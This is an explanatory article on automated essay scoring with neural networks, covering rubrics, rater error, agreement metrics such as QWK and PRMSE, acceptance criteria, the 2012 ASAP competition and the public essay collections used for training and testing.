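# Automated essay scoring with neural networks: how accurate it is and where it fails across prompts and writers

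## What an essay-scoring system is asked to do

Automated essay scoring uses a computer program to give an essay the score that a trained human grader would give it. Testing companies use it mainly because human scoring is slow and expensive. ETS, the Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE and TOEFL, cites the cost of human raters, the logistics of organizing them and their "less-than-perfect" judgment. Research on the subject began in the 1960s. The programs have since gone from using a few dozen counts of words and punctuation marks to using large neural networks, but the task has stayed much the same. Researchers judge the programs' scores by how closely they match the scores people gave.

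### One letter about computers

Li and Ng (2024) work through a real example in *Automated Essay Scoring*, a position paper on the state of the field. The example is from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP) collection, a large set of student essays from a 2012 competition. The prompt, or writing task, first describes a dispute over whether computers are good for society. Supporters say computers improve hand-eye coordination and let people learn about faraway places and talk with others online. Critics worry that people exercise less and spend less time with family. The student has to write to a local newspaper, giving an opinion on the effects of computers and persuading readers to agree.

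The student who wrote this letter favors computers and gives three reasons. They help students look up research or a formula for schoolwork. They entertain people through social networks, television and music. They also let people talk to friends in other countries and home-schooled children reach others their age. The spelling is poor throughout ("benifet", "resson"). The letter earned a 3 on a scale from 1 to 6.

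The basis for that 3 is a rubric, the written description of what an essay must show to earn each score. These are its middle levels, slightly condensed:

| | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | General reasons; details bare or list-like | Minimal elaboration; details more general than specific | Adequate elaboration; general and specific details mixed |
| Organization | Little or none | Some | Satisfactory |
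| Fluency | May be awkward and confused, or simplistic | May be awkward in parts, with few transitions | May be somewhat fluent, with some transitions |
| Awareness of audience | May be slight | Some | Adequate |

Li and Ng's explanation follows these rows. The letter takes a position but gives it little support. The student names some kinds of website but never explains how computers improve access to entertainment. The letter has an introduction, a body with three points and a conclusion, but the ideas within each point are poorly connected. The transitions are awkward, and "so as you can see" appears three times. The student shows some awareness of audience by addressing the newspaper, but doesn't make clear what the editor is supposed to do.

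This rubric doesn't mention spelling or grammar at any of its six levels, so a program that marked the letter down for "benifet" would be using a criterion that isn't in the rubric. Neighboring scores are distinguished by words like "minimal" and "adequate", so a strict reader could call the entertainment point list-like and give the letter a 2 without misreading anything.

The 3 is a holistic score, one number for the overall quality of an essay. A trait score covers a single aspect, such as organization or word choice. One holistic score can reflect many traits. In their survey *Automated Essay Scoring*, Li and Ng extract six from the GRE's description of an outstanding essay: clarity of thesis, development, persuasiveness, organization, coherence and technical quality. Some of these are far easier for programs to judge than others. A grammar checker can catch most grammatical errors, but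 judging whether an argument is persuasive may require a deep understanding of its content.

A dataset on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data and models, has trait scores for other essays on the same computers prompt. Essay 108 argues that computers help with homework, contact with relatives at war and online job applications. It has a 4 for content and a 3 for each of organization, word choice, sentence fluency and conventions (spelling, punctuation and the like). Essay 109, on distant friends and programs that teach typing, has a 3 for content and a 4 for each of the other traits. Neither student could tell from a holistic score alone which traits were weaker.

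### Two raters, one score

In large examinations, two trained raters usually score each essay independently. They first practice on sample essays until their scores agree reasonably well. Under a common rule, a third, more experienced rater scores the essay if the first two scores differ by more than one point.

The rules for setting the final score differ even within ASAP. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that the final score on the computers prompt is the average of the two raters' scores, while on two other prompts it is one rater's score or that of a third, expert rater. On those two prompts, trained raters using the same rubric gave identical scores to 77.1% and 62.2% of the essays. Averaging softens such differences because one rater's harshness can offset the other's leniency, whereas a single rater's score keeps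 whatever error that rater made.

A scoring program learns from these final scores. It has no access to writing quality itself, only to numbers that raters assigned, and those numbers are a noisy stand-in. Statisticians write this as a simple sum:

observed score = true score + error

An essay's true score is roughly the average it would get if a great many raters read it. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy* (2026) simulates 1,000 essays scored from 0 to 10 by two raters, each of whom reports the true score plus a random error. A program that output every true score exactly would still disagree with both raters, because the raters are sometimes wrong.

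*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy* concludes that raters' agreement with each other does not limit how well a program can agree with them, and under its assumptions this is right. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, a paper on ETS's own scoring program, held that exceeding human agreement rates is theoretically impossible. But two raters' scores both contain error, while a perfect program's scores would contain none, so the program would agree with a rater more closely than a second rater does. Take correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they have no linear relation. If two raters with independent and equally large errors correlate at 0.64, the true scores correlate with either rater at 0.80, the square root of 0.64. The same reasoning applies to quadratic weighted kappa (QWK),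 the field's standard measure of agreement. A program can therefore agree with a rater better than a second rater does and still be well short of perfect.

All of this assumes that the errors are random. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which discusses human labels in machine learning generally, warns that they often are not. Some items are harder to judge than others, some judges are consistently less reliable, and the same judge can perform differently from one occasion to the next. Random errors tend to average out over thousands of essays, but a bias that most raters share remains, and a program will probably learn it. If the program is then tested on how well it agrees with those same raters, the shared bias will be counted as accuracy.

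### From counting commas to learned representations

Ellis Page, an educational psychologist who had taught high-school English, began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. He described how it worked three years later in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. He coined two words for the central difficulty. A "trin" is a quality that matters to a human judge, such as apt word choice. A "prox" is something a computer can count, such as the share of uncommon words, that tends to accompany a trin, and the program worked entirely with proxes.

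At least four teachers judged each of 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12, and clerks typed the essays onto punched cards. The computer then measured 30 proxes, including the number of commas, the number of spelling errors and average word length. Multiple regression, which finds the weighted sum of measurements that best matches a target, turned the proxes into a predicted grade. The predictions correlated with the teachers' judgments at 0.71. The best single proxes were the variation in word length (0.53) and average word length (0.51), compared with 0.32 for essay length.

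In a harder check, Page used weights from one batch of 138 essays to grade 138 essays by other students. He then printed the correlations among five judges (four teachers and the computer) under the title "Which One is the Computer?" Every pair of judges had a correlation between 0.44 and 0.61, and for practical purposes nobody could pick out the machine. This was a striking result for 1967, but the standard was easy to meet because the teachers did not agree very well with each other.

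Page had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, with eight ratings for each essay, and used the same 30 proxes to predict the ratings. After corrections for chance and for the raters' unreliability, the correlation was 0.78 for creativity, where critics had expected the method to fail. The correlation for ideas was equally high, and the lowest was 0.64, for organization. Page attributed the computer's remaining errors to the human ratings. A more obvious explanation for the organization result, which he mentions elsewhere in the paper, is that his programs largely ignored the order of things in an essay. None of the 30 proxes measures creativity, so the program could predict those ratings only because they correlated with features it could count.

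ETS built the best-known successor, e-rater, and has used it since 1999. *Automated Scoring Using A Hybrid Feature Identification Technique* (1998) describes the first version, which used regression to select the useful features and set their weights separately for each essay question. In *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, Ben-Simon and Bennett objected to this approach, then common, because the features and weights could change from one prompt to the next and might suit one particular group of raters without being based on a developed theory of good writing.

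The second version of e-rater was partly an answer to such complaints. Attali and Burstein cut more than 60 features down to ten:

- four error rates, for grammar, usage, mechanics and style
- organization, and the average length of the essay's parts
- vocabulary level and average word length
- two comparisons of the essay's words with those in already scored essays on the same prompt

The program puts each feature on a common scale, multiplies it by a weight, adds up the results and adjusts the total so its scores have the same average and spread as a human rater's. Organization and development generally carried the most weight. The two comparisons with other essays on the prompt carried 15% of the weight on average.

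These are hand-made features, meaning measurements that people chose, and they have clear limits. The organization feature compares an essay with a five-paragraph model that has an introduction, three supported main points, and a conclusion. The letter about computers has most of these parts, so it would probably score well on a measure of this kind. But the measure would not detect that the ideas within each point are poorly connected, a problem Li and Ng point to.

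With neural networks, researchers don't have to choose which features of an essay to measure. A neural network is a mathematical function with layers of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, researchers convert an essay's words into numbers, run them through the network to get a score, and compare that score with the human one. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the gap. After many rounds over many essays, the network's scores come close to the raters'. In computing a score, the network turns each essay into a list of numbers, called its representation, and training pushes essays of similar quality toward similar lists. Li and Ng note that the output is hard to interpret. No one can tell from a learned representation how much commas counted, as anyone could from Page's formula.

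The essays used to set the weights are the training set. The test set is a separate group of scored essays that researchers use only to check the result, like the second batch of 138 in Page's experiment. Keeping the two sets separate matters more for neural networks than it did for Page, because a function with millions of weights can fit chance patterns in its training essays and seem much more accurate than it is.

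Scored essays are much scarcer than ordinary text. A language model is a neural network trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or a missing one, and in the process it learns a great deal about grammar, meaning and the world. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on scored essays. The model has already learned English from ordinary text, so it only needs the scored essays to learn how to grade. One of Li and Ng's examples is R2BERT, a 2020 scorer that fine-tunes BERT, a language model from Google. Recent large language models can also score essays without fine-tuning, using a rubric given as written instructions, even with no scored essays as examples.

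### Familiar prompts and new ones

Most early neural systems did within-prompt scoring, in which the training and test essays answer the same prompt. For example, a program trained on letters about computers grades more letters about computers. In cross-prompt scoring, the program grades essays on a prompt that had no scored essays in its training data. According to Li and Ng, within-prompt scorers often get considerably worse on a new prompt, and some researchers have argued that the within-prompt setting is impractical for that reason. To restore the accuracy, someone has to score new essays by hand and retrain the program, which brings back much of the expense that automation was meant to save.

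Part of the difficulty is vocabulary. Certain words and examples will be more common in strong letters about computers than in weak ones, and a program can learn to reward them, but they don't help it grade a story or an essay on another subject. E-rater's two vocabulary comparisons, for example, can't be made without scored essays on the same prompt.

The kind of writing also changes from prompt to prompt. ASAP contains persuasive essays, narratives and answers to a source text, and raters do not score the same traits for all of them. For instance, they do not score organization in answers to a source text. The qualities that earned a 4 for a letter to a newspaper may not matter in a story, and the new prompt may have its own rubric and score range.

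Attali and Burstein offer some evidence that the problem can be mild. They fitted one e-rater model to all the prompts in a testing program and found that it agreed with human raters about as well as separate models for each prompt did, even without the two vocabulary comparisons. But the prompts within each program were meant to be interchangeable, raters scored them by the same standards, and the common model was fitted to essays on all of them. This is much easier than scoring essays on a prompt that was absent from the training data.

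## How agreement with human graders is measured

The simplest measure of how closely a program's scores match the raters' is exact agreement, the share of essays on which the two scores are equal. Adjacent agreement is the share on which they differ by at most one point. Both measures are easy to understand, but a program that has learned nothing can do well on them, which is the main reason researchers prefer QWK.

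### QWK worked through on 12,100 essays

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a fine-tuned language model to sort 12,100 TOEFL essays into three bands. The rows of this table show the bands that ETS's raters chose, and the columns show the bands the model chose.

| | Model: low | Model: medium | Model: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters: low | 766 | 562 | 2 | 1,330 |
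| Raters: medium | 268 | 5,579 | 721 | 6,568 |
| Raters: high | 0 | 1,134 | 3,068 | 4,202 |
| Total | 1,034 | 7,275 | 3,791 | 12,100 |

The model gave 9,413 essays the same band as the human raters, an exact agreement of 77.79%. It was off by two bands on only two essays, so adjacent agreement, which counts scores within one band of the raters', is 99.98%.

QWK weights each miss by the square of its size, so a one-band miss counts 1 and a two-band miss counts 4. The model made 2,685 one-band misses and 2 two-band misses, so the observed disagreement is 2,685 + (2 × 4) = 2,693.

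The next step is to work out how much disagreement chance would produce. Suppose the model had assigned the same number of essays to each band, but without any relation to the raters' choices. It put 3,791 of the 12,100 essays in the high band, so about 417 of the raters' 1,330 low essays would have landed there by luck (1,330 × 3,791 ÷ 12,100), and each would count 4. Doing this for every cell and adding up gives about 9,048. QWK is then

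1 − 2,693 ÷ 9,048 = 0.702

The model's disagreement with the raters was about 30% of what chance would give. In general notation,

QWK = 1 − (Σ w·O) ÷ (Σ w·E)

where the sums run over all the cells of the table. O is the number of essays in a cell, E is the number expected by chance (row total × column total ÷ number of essays), and w is the squared distance between the two scores. Some authors also divide every weight by the largest possible one, which makes no difference because the divisor cancels.

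### What "within one point" is worth

A program that answered "medium" for every essay would match the raters on 6,568 essays, or 54.3%. Its adjacent agreement would be 100%, slightly better than the real model's, because no band is more than one step from medium. Its QWK would be 0, because the observed disagreement, 1,330 + 4,202 = 5,532, would equal the disagreement expected by chance.

In November 2026 CoGrader, a company that makes an AI essay grader for teachers, announced that its scores were within one point of the official ones on 98.3% of 1,764 responses to STAAR, the Texas state tests. CoGrader ran the study itself. Its press release, which EdTech Chronicle published as *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026), gives rates of 99.7% for short answers and 96.0% for essays, which implies that roughly six in ten of the responses were short answers.

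According to CoGrader's product page *AI STAAR SCR Grader*, short answers are scored from 0 to 2. A program that gave every short answer a 1 would therefore be within one point 100% of the time and would beat CoGrader's grader on this measure. Essays are scored from 0 to 5, so the 96.0% is harder to get by guessing, though how much harder depends on how the official scores were spread. If most essays had a 1, 2 or 3, for instance, a program that gave every essay a 2 would also do well.

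Gil Flores, CoGrader's chief executive, defended the one-point margin as the state's own standard for two human raters. That is true for essays but not for short answers. *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a Texas Education Agency technical report on the state's reading and writing tests, describes a rule under which an expert steps in if two raters differ by more than one point on an essay trait. On short answers, an expert steps in if they differ at all.

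CoGrader's exact agreement rate of 80.4% is more informative. The company compares it with 63% to 75% for two trained raters, but whether that comparison is fair depends on the mix of questions. In the Texas report, two raters gave identical scores to about 94% of one-point short answers, 76% of two-point short answers, and 60% to 74% of essays, depending on the trait and grade.

The choice of test responses also casts doubt on CoGrader's results. CoGrader took the responses from the state's published scoring guides and rater-training materials. It also calibrates its grader with examples from the scoring guides, so some of the test responses may have been among those examples. Responses that the state picked to teach a rubric may also be easier to score than ordinary ones.

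### Score range, spread and averages

QWK has weaknesses too. The disagreement expected by chance, which it divides by, depends on how widely the scores vary. For each essay it equals

variance of the human scores + variance of the machine scores + (difference between the two averages)²

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. When most essays get similar scores, the variance is small, and the same errors lower quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) more than they would if the scores were spread out.

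A lower QWK for one group of writers doesn't necessarily mean that the model made more errors on their essays. Gayed's corpus has 1,100 essays by German speakers and 1,100 by Arabic speakers, and the model made about 260 one-band errors on each group. Exact agreement was almost the same, at 76.5% and 76.1%, but QWK was 0.531 for the German speakers and 0.687 for the Arabic speakers. QWK compares the actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, which depends on how the scores are distributed. The raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band and only 1% in the low band, while the Arabic speakers' essays were spread over all three bands. The disagreement expected by chance was therefore about 550 for the German speakers and about 840 for the Arabic speakers, so a similar number of errors lowered QWK more for the German speakers.

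The number of points on the scale matters as well. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) warns that QWK tends to be lower on short scales than on long ones, while exact agreement tends to be higher. The Texas results show both effects in the same essays. Two raters each score an essay's conventions from 0 to 2, and the state reports the sum, from 0 to 4. The scoring engine imitates this with two models, one for each rater. For grade 4:

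| Conventions, grade 4 | Exact agreement | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| First model and first rater (0–2) | 63.3% | 0.67 |
| Second model and second rater (0–2) | 69.8% | 0.73 |
| Sum of the models and sum of the raters (0–4) | 54.4% | 0.82 |

Adding the scores made exact agreement look much worse and QWK look much better for the same models and essays. Part of the rise in QWK is a real gain, because some errors cancel when two scores are added. Still, comparing a QWK of 0.82 on one test with 0.73 on another can be misleading if the tests use different scales.

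Averages over several prompts can hide both kinds of problem. In one check of the Texas engine on 16 short-answer questions, the engine matched the final human score exactly 87.8% of the time on average, while two raters matched each other 84.8% of the time. On one grade 10 question, however, the figures were 77.0% for the engine and 84.1% for the raters. That gap exceeded the state's limit, though on a much larger sample it narrowed to 4.6 points, which was within the limit.

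The spread of scores also differs between prompts. Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses*, used seven prompts from PERSUADE, a public collection of essays by US students. The standard deviation of the scores (the square root of the variance) was 1.20 on a prompt about the Electoral College and 0.81 on one about a cowboy who went to sea. Suppose a program's squared errors averaged 0.4 on both prompts, and its scores had the same average and spread as the raters'. Its QWK would be 0.86 on the first prompt and 0.70 on the second, even though its average squared error was the same. The average QWK of 0.78 would not describe its agreement with raters on either prompt. Pooling the essays from all prompts doesn't solve this problem, because if some prompts have higher average scores than others, pooling widens the spread and can raise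 QWK.

### Harsh and lenient machines

The standardized mean difference (SMD) measures how far a program's scores are above or below human raters' scores on average. It is the average machine score minus the average human score, divided by a standard deviation, either that of the human scores or one that combines both sets. On a grade 3 short answer in Texas, the engine's average was 0.91 and the raters' was 0.81. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation, about 0.75, gives an SMD of 0.13, so the engine scored about an eighth of a standard deviation higher than the raters.

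The SMD can be near zero even when many individual scores are wrong. In Gayed's table, the model placed 1,285 essays too high and 1,402 too low. If the bands count as 1, 2 and 3, these errors nearly cancel and the SMD is about −0.02, even though more than a fifth of the essays are in the wrong band. Errors can also cancel between groups of students if the model scores one group too high and another too low. ETS therefore recommends calculating the SMD separately for each group, and its researchers have also proposed comparing students from different groups who received the same human score.

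### Human agreement as a yardstick

A QWK of 0.75 may be poor on a question that is easy to score and excellent on one where trained raters often disagree. Testing companies therefore compare a program's agreement with a human rater to the agreement between two human raters on the same task. ACT (2023), the company behind the college-entrance test, and the state of Texas both evaluate scoring engines this way.

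This benchmark is only as reliable as the sample of double-scored essays used to calculate it. On the conventions trait in grade 10, Texas raters had a QWK of 0.69 with each other in a large random sample and 0.79 in the smaller set that the engine's developers held back for testing. The second figure was higher because the developers received mainly responses on which both raters had agreed, and Texas Education Agency acknowledges that this made the human figures "falsely high". Careless raters cause the opposite error, which favors vendors because low human agreement is easier for an engine to match. ETS warns that when two raters' QWK is below 0.60, the programs it trains on their scores are nearly always too inaccurate to use.

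Programs now often agree with a human rater more closely than a second rater does. In the large Texas sample, the second of the engine's two models did so on all 16 combinations of grade and trait, by 0.03 to 0.07. The developers had used about a sixth of those essays to build and test the engine, which may have slightly inflated its agreement. But the result isn't surprising, because a program trained on thousands of scores can average out much of the random error in a second rater's score.

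Even so, the engine was well short of perfect. On the grade 3 ideas trait, the raters' QWK was 0.74, so a program with no error would have reached about 0.86, the square root of 0.74. The two models scored 0.76 and 0.80.

### Agreement with an error-free score

Measurement specialists have a statistic that removes the raters' random error from the comparison. It is called the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE), and Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, give the formula. The target is the essay's true score. Nobody can observe it, but if some essays have two human scores, the differences between those scores show how large the raters' errors typically are. Then

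PRMSE = 1 − (program's squared error against raters − raters' error variance) ÷ variance of the true scores

Suppose, for example, that the human scores on a prompt have a variance of 1 and two raters correlate at 0.75. True scores then account for 0.75 of the variance and rater error for the other 0.25. If a program's mean squared error against the raters' scores is 0.40, then 0.25 of that is the raters' own error, and the program's error against the true scores is 0.15. Its PRMSE is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80. The second rater, with an error of 0.25, would get 0.67. A perfect program would get 1, and a program that gave every essay the average score would get 0.

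Casabianca and colleagues apply the formula to a question from an English test for school students, which asked them to describe a picture and was scored from 0 to 2. Two raters' scores correlated at 0.823. ETS's program had a QWK of 0.896 with a rater and a PRMSE of 0.986, so almost all of its apparent disagreement with the rater came from the rater's error.

They then made the program's scores worse on purpose to see how students' results would change. Adding random noise lowered PRMSE to 0.464 and QWK to 0.565. On the shortest version of the test, the share of students placed in the same performance level as with human scoring fell from 98.8% to 90.0%, even though this one question carried less than 9% of the points. Raising all the scores by more than half a standard deviation lowered PRMSE to 0.661, but QWK was still 0.783, which many testing programs would accept.

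PRMSE's main practical drawback is that it needs essays with at least two human scores. In this study, only 568 of 11,532 students had them. PERSUADE's public version has one score for each essay, so Zhang and colleagues could not evaluate their programs against true scores. Small double-scored samples may also give unreliable estimates. Casabianca and colleagues mention another question with a QWK of 0.86, an SMD of 0.01 and a PRMSE of only 0.25. These three figures seem unlikely to describe the same responses, because large errors would lower the QWK. The PRMSE may have come from a small or unusual subset.

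PRMSE also does not remove bias that the raters share, since that bias is part of the true score. Even so, its use is spreading beyond ETS's programs. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports it alongside QWK for graders built on generative AI, on the grounds that QWK treats a single fallible human score as the truth.

### How good is good enough

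The best-known acceptance criteria come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. As ETS and the Texas Education Agency state them, they are:

| Measure | Criterion |
|---|---|
| QWK or correlation between machine and human scores | At least 0.70 |
| Machine–human QWK compared with human–human QWK | Less than 0.10 lower |
| SMD, all students | No more than 0.15 in either direction |
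| SMD, each group of students | Commonly 0.10 or 0.15 in either direction |

The threshold is 0.70 because a correlation of 0.70, when squared, is about 0.5, which means the program accounts for about half of the variation in the human scores. That is a modest requirement, and the choice of half is based on convention rather than evidence about how much error students can tolerate.

Testing bodies still use these criteria. In 2023, Casabianca and colleagues described them as widely used, and Texas applied them in spring 2024. Where Texas had scores from two human raters for comparison, it required the automated scores' QWK to be less than 0.10 below the QWK between the humans. It also required exact agreement to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the human level, a rule it took from PARCC, a group of states that had developed tests together. Texas had no such human comparison for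 the summed essay scores, so it used the fixed minimum QWK of 0.70. The SMD limit of 0.15 applied to all scores.

Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for high-stakes tests in which automated scores complement human scoring. In Texas, the engine's score was the only one for about 72% of responses. The criteria were not meant for this arrangement, and there is a case for setting stricter ones when no person reads the essay.

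ETS now sets its thresholds according to how a test uses the scores. It treats a PRMSE of 0.70 as the usual minimum and asks for about 0.95 if a program is to replace a rater with no other change to the scoring. Between those values, the choice depends on the stakes, the weight of the question and what else is known about the program. In one case study, ETS considered 0.75 sufficient for a high-stakes test with only two essays because a person also scored each essay and the program's features were well understood. In another, a complex model was the only scorer on a low-stakes test with many questions, and ETS chose 0.80 for a closely related statistic, the squared correlation with the true score. It suggested that 0.90 or even 0.95 might be right if the stakes were high and there were fewer questions.

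A fixed minimum for QWK is harder to defend because QWK depends so much on the scale. All the summed essay scores in Texas passed the 0.70 minimum, with values from 0.81 to 0.92. If the state had applied the same minimum to the grade 4 conventions scores before adding them up, the first model would have failed with 0.67, and so would the human raters, who also had 0.67 with each other.

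## The essay collections used for training and testing

Researchers outside the testing companies depend on a few public collections of scored essays. They have probably used ASAP most, and many published accuracy figures come from it alone.

### ASAP's eight prompts

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a US charity, sponsored the 2012 competition that produced ASAP. According to Perelman's *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024), the organizers spent three months asking every state for essays and ended up with 22,029 from six states, all scored by human raters. They published about 60% of the essays with their scores and held back the rest to test the competing programs. Researchers now usually use "ASAP" to mean the 12,978 published essays.

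The students, in grades 7 to 10, answered eight prompts of three kinds. Prompt 1 (the letter about computers) and prompt 2 called for persuasion, and prompts 7 and 8 called for narratives. For the other four, which were source-dependent, students read a passage and then answered a question about it. For prompt 3, they read about a bicycle trip and explained how the features of the setting affected the cyclist. For prompt 6, they described the obstacles builders faced in trying to let airships dock at the Empire State Building.

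Most of the texts are short. The average length was over 360 words on prompts 1, 2 and 8 but only 99 to 173 words on the other five, well under a typed, double-spaced page. On prompts 3 to 6, raters scored the student's understanding of the passage rather than the writing, and the scoring materials for prompts 5 and 6 describe them as reading tests. For prompt 6, raters looked for eight listed obstacles, such as flammable gases and violent air currents. Perelman, whose only programming class was in 1967, was fairly confident that he could write a program that scored these answers well by counting key words and phrases.

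The scales also differ, so a one-point error that is serious on prompt 3 is trivial on prompt 8. Raters used 0 to 3 on prompts 3 and 4, and 0 to 4 on prompts 5 and 6. On prompt 1, the final score in the competition was the sum of two scores from 1 to 6, so it ranged from 2 to 12. The average final score on prompt 8 was about 37.

To protect the students, the organizers replaced names and other identifying details with placeholders, but some ordinary words were replaced by mistake. In the copy on Hugging Face, one student's essay about the cyclist reads "the thought of there @MONTH1 be a car", apparently because software treated "may" as a month. The letter about computers has a placeholder for a capitalized word where the student almost certainly wrote "My". The organizers also removed all the paragraph breaks, so no program could use them to judge how a student had organized an essay.

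### The 2012 comparison with human raters

One of the competition's two parts was an open contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data analysis competitions. Three teams shared $100,000, as Quillen reported in *Hewlett Automated-Essay-Grader Winners Announced* (2012). The first prize of $60,000 went to Jason Tigg, a British particle physicist, Stefan Henß, a German graduate student, and Momchil Georgiev, a data analyst at the US National Weather Service. None of the winners had a background in education, according to the foundation's press release, which Getting Smart published as *Hewlett Foundation Announces Winners of Essay Scoring Technology Competition*. Evidently a program could do well on ASAP without being based on an expert theory of good writing.

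The other part compared nine commercial programs, including those of ETS and Pearson, with human raters. Mark Shermis, dean of education at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner, a data scientist, presented the results in April 2012. They concluded that automated scoring could produce scores similar to human scores. The university's press release went further and announced "virtually identical levels of accuracy". These are the QWK figures, as Perelman reproduces them:

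| Prompt | How the final score was set | Two raters with each other | Median program with final score | Range of the nine programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, persuasive | Sum of two raters | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.66–0.82 |
| 2, persuasive: writing | First rater | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62–0.74 |
| 2, persuasive: conventions | First rater | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.55–0.69 |
| 3, source-dependent | Higher of two raters | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.75 |
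| 4, source-dependent | Higher of two raters | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.67–0.81 |
| 5, source-dependent | Higher of two raters | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.64–0.82 |
| 6, source-dependent | Higher of two raters | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65–0.81 |
| 7, narrative | Sum of two raters | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58–0.84 |
| 8, narrative | Sum of two raters, sometimes a third | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60–0.73 |

The median program is ahead of the raters in five rows and behind in four. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, objected that the two weren't comparable, because the raters had to match each other while the programs had to match the final score.

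The scoring rule matters most on prompts 3 to 6, where the final score is the higher of the two raters' scores. If one rater gives an answer a 2 and the other gives it a 3, the final score is 3, so a program that outputs 3 is counted as correct even though the raters disagreed. A program trained on such scores will also learn to lean toward the higher score on borderline answers, which a rater has no reason to do. Perelman compares this to a hiring test in which only one of two applicants knows in advance that the higher of two earlier scores will be the right answer.

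Comparing each rater with the final score would be no fairer, because that score is nearly always one that a rater gave. On prompt 5, the two raters gave identical scores to 59% of the answers, but they matched the final score on 77% and 79%. The median program matched the final score on 68%, which is higher than the raters' agreement with each other but lower than their agreement with the final score.

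Prompt 2 allows the fairest comparison between a human rater and the programs. The first rater's score was the final score, so the second rater and the programs were all judged against it. The second rater's QWK was higher than that of all nine programs, by at least 0.06 for writing and 0.07 for conventions.

Perelman saw no bias against the raters on prompts 1, 7 and 8, where the final score was a sum, but there is some. A sum of two scores has proportionally less random error than either score alone, which makes it easier to match. If the raters' errors are independent and equally large, then

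correlation with one rater = correlation with the sum × √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

where r is the correlation between the two raters. On prompt 1, r was 0.73 and the median program correlated with the sum at 0.80, which implies a correlation of about 0.74 with a single rater. The same calculation gives 0.72 on prompt 7, where r was also 0.72, and roughly 0.63 on prompt 8, where r was 0.61. On these three prompts, then, the typical program was about as good as a second rater.

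One of Perelman's own comparisons is unfair to the programs. He points out that the raters' exact agreement on prompt 1 was 64%, 17 percentage points above the best program's. But the raters were matching scores from 1 to 6, while the programs had to match a sum from 2 to 12. Exact agreement is harder on a longer scale, as the Texas conventions scores showed.

Perelman also complains that Shermis and Hamner reported no tests of significance. Nine programs, nine sets of scores and five measures gave 405 chances for a program to look good by luck, and the smallest test set had only 304 essays. Shermis conceded to Inside Higher Ed in March 2013 that he had not done a regression analysis, which he said was one of the conditions he had accepted in order to test the vendors' software. He also said that Perelman's criticisms mostly didn't make sense, and that someone with the right skills could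 analyze the work further.

The dispute continued for several years. *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* (Perelman, 2017), a report on plans to use scoring programs in Australia's national school tests, notes that the research team later released the raw scores of seven of the nine programs. Shermis published a journal version of the study in 2014 with a fairly long list of limitations, and he disputed the importance of the higher-score rule. Perelman also cites a reanalysis in *Validity and Automated Scoring* (Bennett and Zhang, 2016), which by his account found the human raters more reliable than the programs. Bennett and Zhang are researchers at ETS, which had a program in the comparison, so they had no obvious motive to favor the raters.

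The results for the 2012 programs support a narrower claim than the press release made. The typical program was about level with a second rater on three prompts and clearly worse on the one prompt with a like-for-like test. The weakest program, MetaMetrics's Lexile Writing Analyser, measured text complexity and had no training on the individual prompts, yet its QWK ranged from 0.55 to 0.67. On prompt 8 it reached 0.63, slightly above the raters' 0.61. ASAP scores must therefore depend heavily on something that a program can measure without knowing the assigned topic.

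### Other collections

ASAP++, which Mathias and Bhattacharyya published in 2018, adds trait scores to the essays on the first six ASAP prompts. The two narrative prompts already had them. Because the essays are the same as those in ASAP, a good result on ASAP++ is no evidence that a program can score other students' writing accurately.

TOEFL11 is the collection of 12,100 essays that Gayed scored. ETS released it in 2013 for research on identifying a writer's native language from an English text, and it has 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 languages. Essay-scoring researchers use its low, medium and high score bands as holistic scores. With only three bands, they can't test whether a program makes finer distinctions, such as between a 4 and a 5 on a six-point rubric.

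PERSUADE has over 25,000 argumentative essays that US middle and high school students wrote on 15 prompts, according to The Learning Agency's *Competition Data*. It came out of the Feedback Prize, a project that, according to The Learning Agency's *Improving Student Writing Through AI*, focused on features such as the use and quality of claims and evidence. Annotators therefore divided each essay into its parts and rated how effective each part was.

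Version 2.0 also gives each essay a holistic score from 1 to 6. Two raters scored every essay, and their agreement, measured by QWK, was 0.745.

PERSUADE also has demographic data on writers, which ASAP lacks, so researchers can check a program's accuracy for different groups of students. The groups can be small, though. On the seven prompts that Zhang and colleagues studied, White students wrote 39% to 49% of the essays, Hispanic students 24% to 30%, Black students 15% to 20%, and Asian and Pacific Islander students 3% to 6%. Each prompt had between 1,372 and 2,167 essays, and the researchers kept a third of them for testing. That leaves at most about 43 test essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students on any one prompt, too few for a precise estimate of QWK.

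ELLIPSE, from the same project, contains about 6,500 essays by English learners, with both holistic and trait scores. It covers 44 prompts, according to *LAILA* (Bashendy, Massoud and colleagues, 2025), a paper that compares essay collections in several languages. That is about 150 essays per prompt, compared with more than 1,600 in ASAP. ELLIPSE is therefore poorly suited to training a separate program on each prompt, but useful for testing whether a single program can score essays on many prompts.

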